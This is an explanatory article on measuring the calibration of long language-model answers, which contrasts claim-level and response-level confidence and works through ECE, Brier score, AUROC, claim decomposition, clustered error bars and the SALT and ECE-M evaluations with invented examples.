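# Claim-level and response-level calibration of long answers from language models

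## Confidence, calibration and the claims in a long answer

When a language model answers a question at length, it makes many factual statements, some of which may be false. Calibration is the agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right. For example, 80% of the statements given a confidence of 0.8 should be true. Weather forecasters were scoring their probabilities by 1950, and machine-learning researchers later applied the idea to image classifiers and then to language models. In a long answer, a confidence can belong to each factual statement, or claim, or to the answer as a whole. Calibration is called claim-level in the first case and response-level in the second, and the two can differ.

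In an invented example, a user asks a model about a chemist, and the model writes that she was born in Vienna, Austria, in 1934, trained as a chemist and won a named prize in 1971. That sentence contains five claims, and some method has assigned a confidence to each.

| Claim | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| She was born in 1934 | 0.90 |
| She was born in Vienna | 0.80 |
| She was born in Austria | 0.85 |
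| She trained as a chemist | 0.90 |
| She won the prize in 1971 | 0.60 |

If the numbers in the table are the probabilities they appear to be, a reader should be fairly sure of the birth year and only slightly more inclined to believe the claim about the prize than to doubt it. How sure to be of the whole answer is harder to say, because it depends on what the reader needs. An editor who wants to paste the sentence into an encyclopedia needs all of it to be right, while a student who wants the gist may be content if most of it is. Neither can judge the whole answer from any single number in the table.

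### When a confidence is right

A confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that stands for the probability that something is true. Putting a number in that range doesn't make it a probability, though, and calibration is the test of whether it behaves like one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave a definition that much later work on language models follows:

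$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

In their illustration, out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. Nobody can therefore call a single claim calibrated or miscalibrated. If the chemist did win her prize, we learn almost nothing about whether 0.60 was the right confidence. To find out, one would have to collect many claims at 0.60, from many answers, and count how many are correct.

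Calibration also differs from accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared an old 5-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one on the same images. The deeper network made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

Since a confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, a finite collection rarely holds many claims with exactly the same one. Researchers therefore sort the claims into bins, say 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are true. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, on which a calibrated model lies along the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the plot down to one number, the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

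$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of claims in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of claims, acc is the share of claims in the bin that are true, and conf is their mean confidence. Overconfidence on some claims can cancel underconfidence on others in the same bin, so ECE depends somewhat on where the bin edges are. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed version of ECE, which doesn't require choosing bins.

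The Brier score does without bins altogether. With $c_i$ for the confidence in claim $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, it is the mean squared difference:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. Brier (1950) proposed the score at the US Weather Bureau, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, because he wanted a rule that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. His original version adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. The modern version for yes-or-no outcomes is half the original score, so it runs from 0 to 1.

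AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random true claim gets a higher confidence than a random false one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0.5 means an ordering no better than chance. Hanley and McNeil explained this interpretation to radiologists in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982), showing that the area equals the probability that a random diseased patient is rated with more suspicion than a random healthy one.

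### Knowing the error rate and knowing the errors

An example with ten claims, six true and four false, shows how the three measures differ. Three methods score the claims. The informed method gives 0.80 to five claims, four of which are true, and 0.40 to the other five, two of which are true. The flat method gives every claim 0.60. The inflated method groups the claims as the informed method does, but gives 0.95 instead of 0.80 and 0.75 instead of 0.40.

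| | Informed | Flat | Inflated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 true claims | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 false claim | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 2 true claims | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3 false claims | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| **ECE** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Brier score** | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| **AUROC** | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The inflated method's ECE is the average of two gaps. The gap is 0.15 on the half of the claims given a confidence of 0.95, of which 80% were true, and 0.35 on the half given 0.75, of which 40% were true. For the informed method's Brier score, each of the four true claims at 0.80 adds 0.04 and the false one adds 0.64, while each of the two true claims at 0.40 adds 0.36 and each of the three false ones adds 0.16. The total is 2.00, or 0.20 per claim. The informed method's AUROC compares confidence within the 24 possible pairs of a true and a false claim. The true claim has the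 higher confidence in 12 pairs, the lower in 2, and the same in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 17/24.

Both the informed and the flat method are perfectly calibrated on these ten claims, but the flat one is useless for telling which claims to doubt. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions this degenerate case, with an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, as a reason to report both numbers. The inflated method orders the claims as well as the informed method does, but every confidence it gives is too high. This doesn't affect its AUROC, which depends only on the order. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that AUROC is also unchanged by temperature scaling, a common correction that makes a model's confidences more or less extreme without reordering them.

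The Brier score penalizes both faults. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes how the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. For the ten claims, uncertainty, which reflects the difficulty of the material, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three methods. Resolution is a credit for sorting the claims into groups whose truth rates differ from the overall 60%. It is worth 0.04 to the informed and inflated methods and nothing to the flat one. Miscalibration adds a penalty of about 0.07 to the inflated method alone, so that method finishes last, behind the flat method, which doesn't distinguish between claims. This is arguably harsh, because the inflated method's fault is easier to repair. Anyone with enough checked claims can read 0.95 as 0.80 and 0.75 as 0.40 and recover the informed method, whereas relabelling can't separate the flat method's true claims from its false ones even partly.

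Training can produce something close to the flat method. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares two ways of training a model to report its confidence, EliCal and Cal-Only, and finds that both usually have similarly low ECE. With few labelled examples, however, Cal-Only has the worse AUROC, apparently because it learns little more than the model's average accuracy.

Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not by itself show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones tend to lie near the extremes. His table lists ten forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. A forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have matched the observed frequency exactly and scored 0.42 on his scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), while the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

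*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published AUROC values for how well language models rank their answers by confidence. On realistic factual questions, they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example, a model with a well-calibrated confidence signal gets 25% of its answers wrong, and withholding enough doubtful answers to reduce that to 5% also discards more than half of the correct ones. The loss becomes negligible only at an AUROC of about 0.95. On this view, models are weak at ranking, and good calibration results have distracted people from that weakness. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats AUROC as less useful than calibration for deployment, since it stays the same when a model inflates all its confidences equally. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what the confidences are used for.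 Removing the least certain tenth of a model's claims requires only the ranking, but deciding whether to print the claim about the chemist's prize, given a confidence of 0.60, requires knowing that about 60% of claims with that confidence are correct.

### From an answer to a list of checked claims

All of these measures require a list of claims and a verdict on each. The now standard way of getting them goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which measures how much of a long text is accurate. It splits the text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

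FActScore (Min et al., 2023) evaluated biographies that three systems wrote of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into facts, annotators revised the split, and a second set of annotators checked each relevant fact against English Wikipedia. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the system. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% of those from ChatGPT and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. These systems date from 2022 and early 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but the procedure is still used.

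Min and colleagues chose the word "supported" deliberately, because they claimed to establish only whether a chosen source backs up each fact, not whether the fact is true in general. They assumed that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every fact counts equally. Biographies satisfy the first two assumptions reasonably well. The third is a simplification, since it treats a wrong prize as no worse than a wrong birth year. The score also ignores omissions, so a model that wrote only "she trained as a chemist" could get full marks.

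Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which one language model splits the text into facts and another checks each fact against retrieved Wikipedia passages. They report an error below 2% for the best variants. This error is the difference between the automatic and human averages for a whole system, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. In their tests, ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than a smaller checker built on LLaMA, but its mistakes were more often wrong verdicts of "supported", and its average was further from the human average for two of the three systems.

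Individual verdicts matter for calibration. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024), which compares claim-level and response-level calibration, reports a combined error of 6.4% for splitting answers into claims and checking them, based on its own manual check of 30 samples. A pessimistic assumption is that all of this error came from wrong verdicts, spread evenly over true and false claims. Claims that deserve a confidence of 0.99 would then appear true only about 93% of the time, and a calibrated model would look overconfident.

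Splitting an answer into claims, or claim decomposition, introduces errors, though they may be modest. A manual review for *VetScore* (2026), a method for verifying long veterinary answers, found issues in 11 of 120 text segments. Five were slight shifts of meaning, and none involved an invented or dropped claim. There is also often no single correct split, and *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that cutting the same text into a different number of claims changes its factuality score. Suppose the chemist was really born in Zurich and the rest of the answer is right. Counting Vienna and Austria as separate claims makes three of five claims true, or 60%, while counting "born in Vienna, Austria" as one claim makes three of four true, or 75%. *DecMetrics* also warns that a splitter may alter a claim so that it passes a check the original would have failed.

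The remaining steps are to give each claim a confidence and compare the confidences with the verdicts. Outside an experiment there are usually no verdicts, so the confidence has to be used in their place. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a pipeline that works without a reference. It splits the answer, scores each piece, and combines the scores into one for the whole answer.

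Confidence scores come mainly from the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens (word fragments), from agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, or from asking the model how likely the claim is to be true. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives a short formula for each. Studies disagree about which method works best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the best method can change with how one measures it, even on identical answers. None of these scores is automatically a probability. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes stated confidence as often mis-scaled and sample agreement as coarse.

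### Why short answers never raised the question

Most research on language model calibration has used short questions with answers of a few words. For example, a model asked only for the chemist's year of birth replies "1934" with a confidence of 0.90. This answer contains one claim, so the answer is correct exactly when the claim is. Claim-level and response-level evaluations then score the same items with the same verdicts, so their ECE, Brier score and AUROC are identical.

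Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) state the assumption explicitly in their paper on *LITCAB*, a method for improving a model's calibration. They treat a phrase or a single sentence as expressing one idea and give it one confidence score. For paragraphs, they extract the claims and score each one separately, because they consider a single score for the whole text unsuitable. The chemist's answer suggests that even one sentence can express more than one idea.

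A thousand answers with five claims each would supply 5,000 verdicts at the claim level but only 1,000 at the response level. The response-level verdicts are also harder to define. If four of the five claims about the chemist are true, each claim has a clear label, but someone must decide what counts as a correct answer before labeling the whole response.

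## Calibration measured claim by claim

Claim-level calibration sidesteps the question of what makes a whole answer correct. It applies the usual definition to single claims. In the notation of the Brier score, the confidences are calibrated at the claim level if

$$P(y_i = 1 \mid c_i = b) = b \quad \text{for every } b \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

In words, among all claims with confidence $b$, a fraction $b$ are true. Claims about chemists, rivers and court cases are all counted together. The formula has no symbol for the answer a claim came from, and this omission matters quite a lot.

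### From token probabilities to claim confidences

Liu and colleagues worked out an early way of measuring this in 2023, for the paragraph-length answers in their LITCAB experiments. It has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5-turbo extracts the claims from the paragraph.
2. The same model finds the passage behind each claim. Since it sometimes rephrases the passage, the procedure picks the sentence that shares the longest string with its reply.
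3. The geometric mean of the token probabilities in that passage becomes the confidence in the claim.
4. GPT-4 decides whether retrieved Wikipedia passages support the claim.

Suppose a passage has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Their product, 0.324, is the probability of that exact wording, and its cube root, 0.69, is the confidence. Taking the root keeps length alone from lowering a passage's score, but the result is no longer the probability of anything in particular. A token can also be improbable just because the model had several good ways of phrasing the same fact. All five claims about the chemist are in one sentence, so matching by sentence would presumably give the birth year and the prize the same confidence.

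For Llama2-7B, a small open model from 2023, this procedure gave an ECE of 0.169 on biographies, 0.045 on encyclopedia-style descriptions of other subjects, and 0.290 on questions that ask for a list of answers. LITCAB, which trains one extra layer to adjust the model's token scores, reduced the ECE on list questions to 0.096 but hardly changed it on biographies (0.166). Temperature scaling raised the ECE on biographies to 0.246. Liu and colleagues had fitted the temperature only on accurate claims, so it probably raised confidence in all claims, including inaccurate ones.

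The November 2025 version of *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* formally defines claim-level calibration without specifying where the confidences come from. It compares five sources of confidence. One, agreement, is the share of 20 further answers to the same prompt that support the claim. In another, self-rating, the model rates its confidence in the claim from 0 to 10. The table shows both for three open models from 2023 and 2024, on biographies and on LongFact, a set of questions covering 38 topics. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search.

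| Model and questions | Agreement: ECE | Agreement: AUROC | Self-rating: ECE | Self-rating: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B, biographies | 0.100 | 0.831 | 0.268 | 0.711 |
| Mistral-7B, biographies | 0.137 | 0.819 | 0.445 | 0.650 |
| Qwen2-7B, biographies | 0.109 | 0.838 | 0.415 | 0.642 |
| Llama3-8B, LongFact | 0.085 | 0.773 | 0.035 | 0.669 |
| Mistral-7B, LongFact | 0.084 | 0.801 | 0.100 | 0.679 |
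| Qwen2-7B, LongFact | 0.063 | 0.819 | 0.035 | 0.626 |

On LongFact, self-rating has the lower ECE for two of the three models but ranks the claims worse for all three. This resembles the flat method from the ten-claim example.

A model that rates nearly every claim highly is right on average if most of the claims are true, as may be the case in LongFact. On the biographies, where only 40% to 50% of the claims were true, the same habit makes it grossly overconfident. Self-rating improves with model size. Its ECE on biographies fell from 0.268 for Llama3-8B to 0.106 for Llama3-70B, while the ECE of agreement stayed at 0.100.

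Small changes to the scoring method can affect calibration as much as the choice of model. Suppose 2 of the 20 further answers support a claim, 1 contradicts it and 17 don't mention it. The claim's agreement score is 2/20, or 0.10. A variant that counts only the 3 answers that mention the claim scores it 2/3, or 0.67, and this variant had an ECE of 0.374 on the Llama3-8B biographies. Mixing agreement and self-rating, with weights that depend on the gap between them, brought the ECE down to 0.041. But those weights had to be tuned on separate checked claims, while the other figures are for raw scores with no such tuning.

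### One pool for all answers

To calculate a claim-level ECE, researchers pool the claims from all answers, so an answer with 40 claims has four times the influence of one with 10. In a hypothetical example, a model writes about a famous chemist and an obscure one, and gives every claim a confidence of 0.80.

| | Claims | True claims | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous chemist | 40 | 36 | 90% |
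| Obscure chemist | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Both, pooled | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Both, each answer weighted equally | | | 65% |

In the pool, the model is perfectly calibrated. If each answer gets equal weight, so that a claim in an answer with $m$ claims counts as $1/m$, the model is overconfident by 0.15. Both figures are legitimate. The first describes a random claim from everything the model wrote, and the second describes a random claim from a random answer. A drawback of pooling is that a model can improve its ECE by writing more about subjects on which it is underconfident, as it is here about the famous chemist. Under either weighting, a reader who asked about the obscure chemist would get claims that are overconfident by 0.80.

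Calculating an ECE for each answer and averaging the results works badly for short answers. If an answer has five claims, each with a confidence of 0.90, the share that are true can be 0.8 or 1.0 but not 0.9, so even a perfectly calibrated model with independent errors would show an average gap of about 0.12.

Pooled calibration also doesn't measure whether false claims occur in the same answers. For example, 100 answers might contain five claims each, all with a confidence of 0.80, and 400 of the 500 claims might be true. The 100 false claims could be spread evenly, one per answer, or concentrated in 20 answers where every claim is false. The ECE is 0 and the Brier score is 0.16 in both cases, because neither formula uses the grouping of claims into answers. But there are no error-free answers in the first case and 80 in the second.

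### How much evidence 6,000 claims provide

The grouping also affects the error bars. If a model has confused the chemist with a namesake, several claims in the answer will be wrong at once, and we learn less from checking the fifth than from checking a claim in a new answer. A standard error calculated as if all claims were independent is therefore too small.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with the same problem in tests that ask several questions about one passage. His remedy is the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences:

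$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in c} d_i\Bigr)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, and $d_i$ is the difference between the score on question $i$ and the mean score. The inner sum adds up these differences within one cluster $c$. If they tend to go in the same direction, they build up before the squaring and the standard error grows, whereas unrelated differences partly cancel. For long answers, each answer is a cluster and each verdict is a score. If every answer has $m$ claims, and any two claims in an answer have correlation $r$, the formula reduces to a simple rule. The $n$ claims carry as much information about the share true as this many independent ones:

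$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0$, every claim counts in full. With $r = 1$, each answer counts as one observation.

Suppose 200 answers have 30 claims each, 80% of the claims are true, and $r$ is 0.2. The denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 6,000 claims are equivalent to about 882 independent ones. The 95% error bar on the share of true claims is 2.6 percentage points either way, whereas the ordinary formula gives 1.0. Doubling the length of the answers to 60 claims would raise the effective number only to about 938, and no length could raise it above 1,000. Doubling the number of answers would double the effective number from 882 to about 1,765.

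Corrections can be this large in practice. Using Anthropic models, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on the reading test DROP, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies an $r$ of roughly 0.28.

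Miller's formula is for ordinary averages, so it doesn't apply directly to ECE, which averages absolute gaps. It does apply within one bin, where the gap between confidence and share true is an ordinary average and $m$ is the number of claims from the same answer that fall into that bin. The correction is mild if an answer's claims are spread over many bins and severe if the model gives nearly every claim a confidence of 0.9. Taking absolute values also turns noise into apparent miscalibration. If all 6,000 claims above had a confidence of 0.80 and the model were perfectly calibrated, the measured ECE would still average about 0.011, compared with 0.004 for independent claims. A practical way to get error bars for ECE is to resample whole answers, with all their claims, and recalculate it each time.

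The claim-level ECE tables in the LITCAB paper and in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* have no error bars. The biography set in the latter covers 500 people. If $r$ were 0.2, those answers would carry no more information than 2,500 independent claims, however many claims they contained, and the share of true claims would have a standard error of at least about one percentage point. On that assumption, the difference between Llama3-8B's ECE of 0.100 and Qwen2-7B's 0.109 could easily be noise, but the difference between 0.100 for agreement and 0.268 for self-rating is too large to be noise.

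### When the verdicts are wrong

Scoring more answers narrows the error bars but doesn't correct wrong verdicts. If a share $\varepsilon$ of verdicts is wrong at random, claims that are true with frequency $p$ will appear true with frequency $p + \varepsilon(1-2p)$. If all of the 6.4% error in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* came from wrong verdicts, claims that are true 80% of the time would appear true 76% of the time. A model that gave those claims a confidence of 0.76 would be underconfident but would appear perfectly calibrated. The paper treats an ECE of about 1% as typical of a well-calibrated model. At that error rate, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a higher measured ECE unless most of its confidences were close to 0.5.

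Noise also pulls AUROC towards 0.5. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, show that with equal numbers of true and false items, random errors in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the verdicts lower an AUROC of $A$ by about $\varepsilon(2A-1)$. Better methods therefore lose more. With 10% of verdicts wrong, a perfect ranking would score 0.90, while a random one would stay at 0.50. By this formula, Llama3-8B's 0.83 on biographies, where nearly half the claims were true, might be 0.88 without the errors.

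Errors can also be systematic. Amit and colleagues warn that verdicts can share a bias with the confidence scores and distort the ranking. For example, a checker that makes the same factual error as the model would mark a confident falsehood as true, and the model would look better than it is.

### A benchmark with exact answers

To remove this noise, Amit and colleagues built SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Each problem has exactly one correct long answer, which a program works out in advance. The six main tasks are predicting the output of code, deducing truth values in logic, computing two kinds of matrix product, translating DNA strands by a fixed rule, and listing all words of a given category in a text. Together they contain 1,748 problems and 54,797 units, such as a single matrix entry. A unit is correct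 only if it exactly matches the unit at the same position in the correct answer, so if an entry should be 135, 13 and -135 are equally wrong.

DNA translation accounts for 53% of the units and matrix multiplication for less than 2%. Scores calculated from all the units together would mostly reflect DNA translation, so Amit and colleagues calculate each score separately for each task and then average over the tasks. Within each task, they still pool the units from all answers.

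Although these units can be scored exactly, they aren't factual claims and don't test what a model remembers about a chemist, for example. Matching by position is also strict. If the correct list is "cat dog horse cow" and a model leaves out the cat, all three of its words are in the wrong place and count as errors. Amit and colleagues defend this by arguing that a correct value in the wrong row of a matrix is often as harmful as a wrong value. They also tried a more lenient alignment, which gave higher accuracy, especially on the logic task.

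They tested more than 50 models, from Qwen2-0.5B (2024) to GPT-5.1 (November 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro, and calculated AUROC in two ways. The pooled version compares correct and incorrect units from any answers, while the within-answer version compares only units from the same answer. The two can differ greatly. Suppose one answer has nine correct units and one incorrect, all with confidence 0.9, and another has two correct and eight incorrect, all with confidence 0.4. The pooled AUROC is 0.85, but the AUROC within each answer is 0.50 because its correct and incorrect units have the same confidence.

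On SALT, the within-answer AUROC for single units was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, little better than guessing. Pooled AUROC was clearly better for whole lines, such as a matrix row, than for single units. ECE depended less on unit size and was, if anything, slightly lower for single units. The within-answer result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use token probabilities to highlight the doubtful parts of an answer. Confidences based on token probabilities still had better ECE and AUROC than those the models gave when asked. Perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean in the LITCAB procedure, was among the best measures for calibration. The plain sum of log-probabilities was best for ranking, even though it penalizes long units.

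Most of these ECE results were measured after recalibration. Amit and colleagues fitted the correction on some units and tested it on others from the same model, task and prompt style. A user with a novel question can't expect to have such closely matched data. The correction that reduced ECE most replaces each score with the share of correct units in its bin, but it made the ranking worse.

Calibration also worsened over the course of an answer. With the mean token probability as the confidence and no recalibration, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to more than 0.5 near the end. Models were less accurate later in the answer, and their token probabilities evidently didn't fall to match. A confidence of 0.9 can therefore correspond to a lower accuracy in the last line than in the first, and a single pooled ECE averages over the difference. This may not hold for every kind of confidence.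 In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, confidences obtained by asking the model about each claim did decline towards the end of the answer.

Reasoning before answering, whether prompted or trained, made models more accurate on SALT and lowered their ECE, but also lowered their AUROC. The improvement in ECE seems to be a by-product of the higher accuracy, because reasoning models were no better calibrated than the others once Amit and colleagues controlled for the share of correct units.

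## What one confidence for a whole answer can mean

If a chatbot displays "70% confident" beside its five claims about the chemist, one reader may take this to mean there is a 70% chance that the whole answer is right, and another that about 70% of the answer is right. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) pointed out this ambiguity in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*. It becomes a practical problem when someone tries to check the number. The table shows three invented batches of ten answers. Each answer has five claims and a displayed confidence of 0.70.

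| Batch | True claims per answer | Answers with no false claim | Mean fraction true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken identity | 5 in seven answers, 0 in three | 70% | 70% |
| Single slips | 5 in seven answers, 4 in three | 70% | 94% |
| Scattered guesses | 4 in five answers, 3 in five | 0% | 70% |

Whether the 0.70 label is calibrated depends on what it means. If it means the chance that the whole answer is free of errors, it is exactly right for mistaken identity and single slips, but far too high for scattered guesses. If it means the share of claims that are true, it is right for mistaken identity and scattered guesses, but 0.24 too low for single slips.

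### Three possible targets

For an answer with $m$ claims, let $F$ be the fraction true:

$$F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i$$

The all-true probability, $a$, is the probability that the answer contains no false claim, so that $F = 1$. It is calibrated if

$$P(F = 1 \mid a = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

One confidence for a whole answer can mean the probability that the entire answer is correct. This treats the answer as a single claim, so ECE, the Brier score and AUROC apply unchanged. An editor who wants to paste the text into an encyclopedia needs this probability.

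The student who wants the gist is better served by the expected fraction true, $e$, which is calibrated if

$$E[F \mid e = p] = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

An answer with five claims can't be exactly 70% true, but the average over many such answers can be. A reliability diagram therefore still works if its vertical axis shows the mean fraction of claims that are true in each bin. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) covers such diagrams for forecasts of averages in general. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* uses the fraction true as its response-level label. Its formal definition refers to the probability of each degree of factuality, but the methods it tests give only one number per answer, so its response-level results seem to be about the expected fraction true.

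The most informative option is a full distribution, $q$, which gives a probability $q(s)$ to every possible fraction $s$. The condition is then

$$P(F = s \mid q) = q(s) \quad \text{for every } s$$

For an answer from the scattered guesses, the right distribution gives a probability of 0.5 that the fraction of true claims is 0.6 and 0.5 that it is 0.8. For an answer from the mistaken identities, it gives a probability of 0.7 that the fraction is 1 and 0.3 that it is 0. The expected fraction is 0.70 in both cases, so a reader could learn only from the distribution that the second answer might be about the wrong person. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) makes the same point about classifiers, where an unlikely outcome can matter a great deal if its consequences are severe.

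A distribution $q$ also determines the other two numbers. The all-true probability $a$ is $q(1)$, and the expected fraction true $e$ is the mean of $q$. So $a$ cannot exceed $e$, because partly true answers count toward $e$ but not $a$. An answer with four true claims out of five, for example, counts as 0.8 toward $e$ and 0 toward $a$.

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) calls the condition on the full distribution auto-calibration. If it holds, the all-true probability and the expected fraction true are calibrated too. But it is very hard to check, because that requires many answers with the same entire list of probabilities. It is more practical to check one value of $s$ at a time. For example, among answers with $q(s) = 0.4$, the fraction true should equal $s$ in 40% of cases. Resin and colleagues call this class-wise calibration and show that it is weaker than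 auto-calibration.

One of their examples has six equally common forecasts for three possible outcomes, which could represent none, one or both of an answer's two claims being true. One forecast gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but they occur with frequencies of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Another forecast also gives "none" a probability of 0.4, but there it occurs with a frequency of only 0.2, so the two errors cancel when someone checks "none" by itself. Errors for the other outcomes cancel in a similar way, so class-wise checks, which test each outcome separately, show perfect calibration. Yet the first forecast implies that 40% of the claims are true on average, when only 30% are.

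### Confidence at every degree of correctness

Huang and colleagues wanted models to make statements of the form "I am x% confident that this answer is y% correct", with a separate x for each y. They treated correctness as a distribution too, because people who grade long answers often disagree. They used four datasets:

- ASQA has ambiguous factual questions whose answers must cover several readings.
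- QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists, with 13 correct entries on average.
- ELI5 has open-ended questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.
- CNNDM has news articles to summarize.

For QAMPARI, a formula compared the model's list with the correct one. For the others, GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 5, and dividing by 5 put the grades on a scale from 0 to 1. It graded each ASQA and ELI5 answer three times. If an answer's three grades were 4, 4 and 3, it would be 0.8 correct with probability 2/3 and 0.6 with probability 1/3.

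These grades differ somewhat from the fraction of an answer's facts that are true. The ASQA rubric gives an answer with about half its facts right a 2, or 0.4, and also takes off points for omissions and irrelevance. The spread of the grades also reflects disagreement about quality, which is different from uncertainty about whether the chemist was born in 1934. As a check, three people graded 75 answers each for ASQA and ELI5. GPT-4's grades correlated with theirs at 0.76 and 0.72, compared with 0.48 and 0.43 for the automatic measures designed for those datasets.

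Huang and colleagues elicited the model's confidence in two ways. In continuous self-evaluation, the model grades its own answer ten times by the same rubric, without seeing a reference answer. If seven grades are 4 out of 5 and three are 2 out of 5, the model counts as 70% confident that the answer is 80% correct and 30% confident that it is 40% correct. In pairwise self-consistency, the model answers the same question ten times, and a program or another model measures how similar the first answer is to each of the other nine. These nine similarities form the confidence distribution. Depending on the task, the measure can compare claims, sentences, named entities or whole answers.

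Treating similarity as correctness is risky because similar answers can share the same error. If all ten answers confuse the chemist with the same namesake, they may agree perfectly, and the model would count as certain that its answer is 100% correct.

To compare confidence with correctness, Huang and colleagues calculate an ECE for each possible grade and weight it by how often that grade occurs:

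$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_{s} P(Y = s)\,\text{ECE}_s$$

Here $Y$ is the graded correctness, and $\text{ECE}_s$ is the ordinary ECE for the event that $Y = s$. ECE-M is therefore a class-wise check, and it can miss miscalibration because of the cancellations described above.

The weights in ECE-M can also hide large errors. For example, a method could always be certain of a 0 when the grades are spread evenly over 1 to 5. For each grade from 1 to 5, its confidence is 0 and the true frequency is 0.2, so the gap is 0.2. The gap for grade 0 is 1, but it gets no weight because that grade never occurs. The ECE-M is therefore only 0.20, even though the method is always certain and always wrong. Something similar happened in the experiments. A baseline that used the likelihood of the model's sentences put most of its confidence on the lowest grade, but its ECE-M on ASQA was 0.282, slightly better than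 self-evaluation's 0.290.

Huang and colleagues noticed this and also reported the correlation between the means of the confidence and correctness distributions, which was 0.007 for that baseline. The table shows both measures for their own two methods, averaged over five models.

| Dataset | Self-evaluation: ECE-M | Self-evaluation: correlation | Self-consistency: ECE-M | Self-consistency: correlation |
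| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASQA | 0.290 | 0.163 | 0.183 | 0.468 |
| QAMPARI | 0.428 | 0.219 | 0.262 | 0.391 |
| ELI5 | 0.312 | 0.269 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| CNNDM | 0.152 | 0.192 | 0.645 | 0.155 |

Self-consistency did better on ASQA and QAMPARI, where answers consist mainly of facts that either match or don't. Self-evaluation had a far lower ECE-M on CNNDM, but this may be because most of the summaries had grades near 0.8, so a model that rated nearly every summary 4 out of 5 would do well. A correlation of only 0.192 fits that explanation. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that class-wise ECE, like ordinary ECE, can be zero for a method that gives every answer the same confidence.

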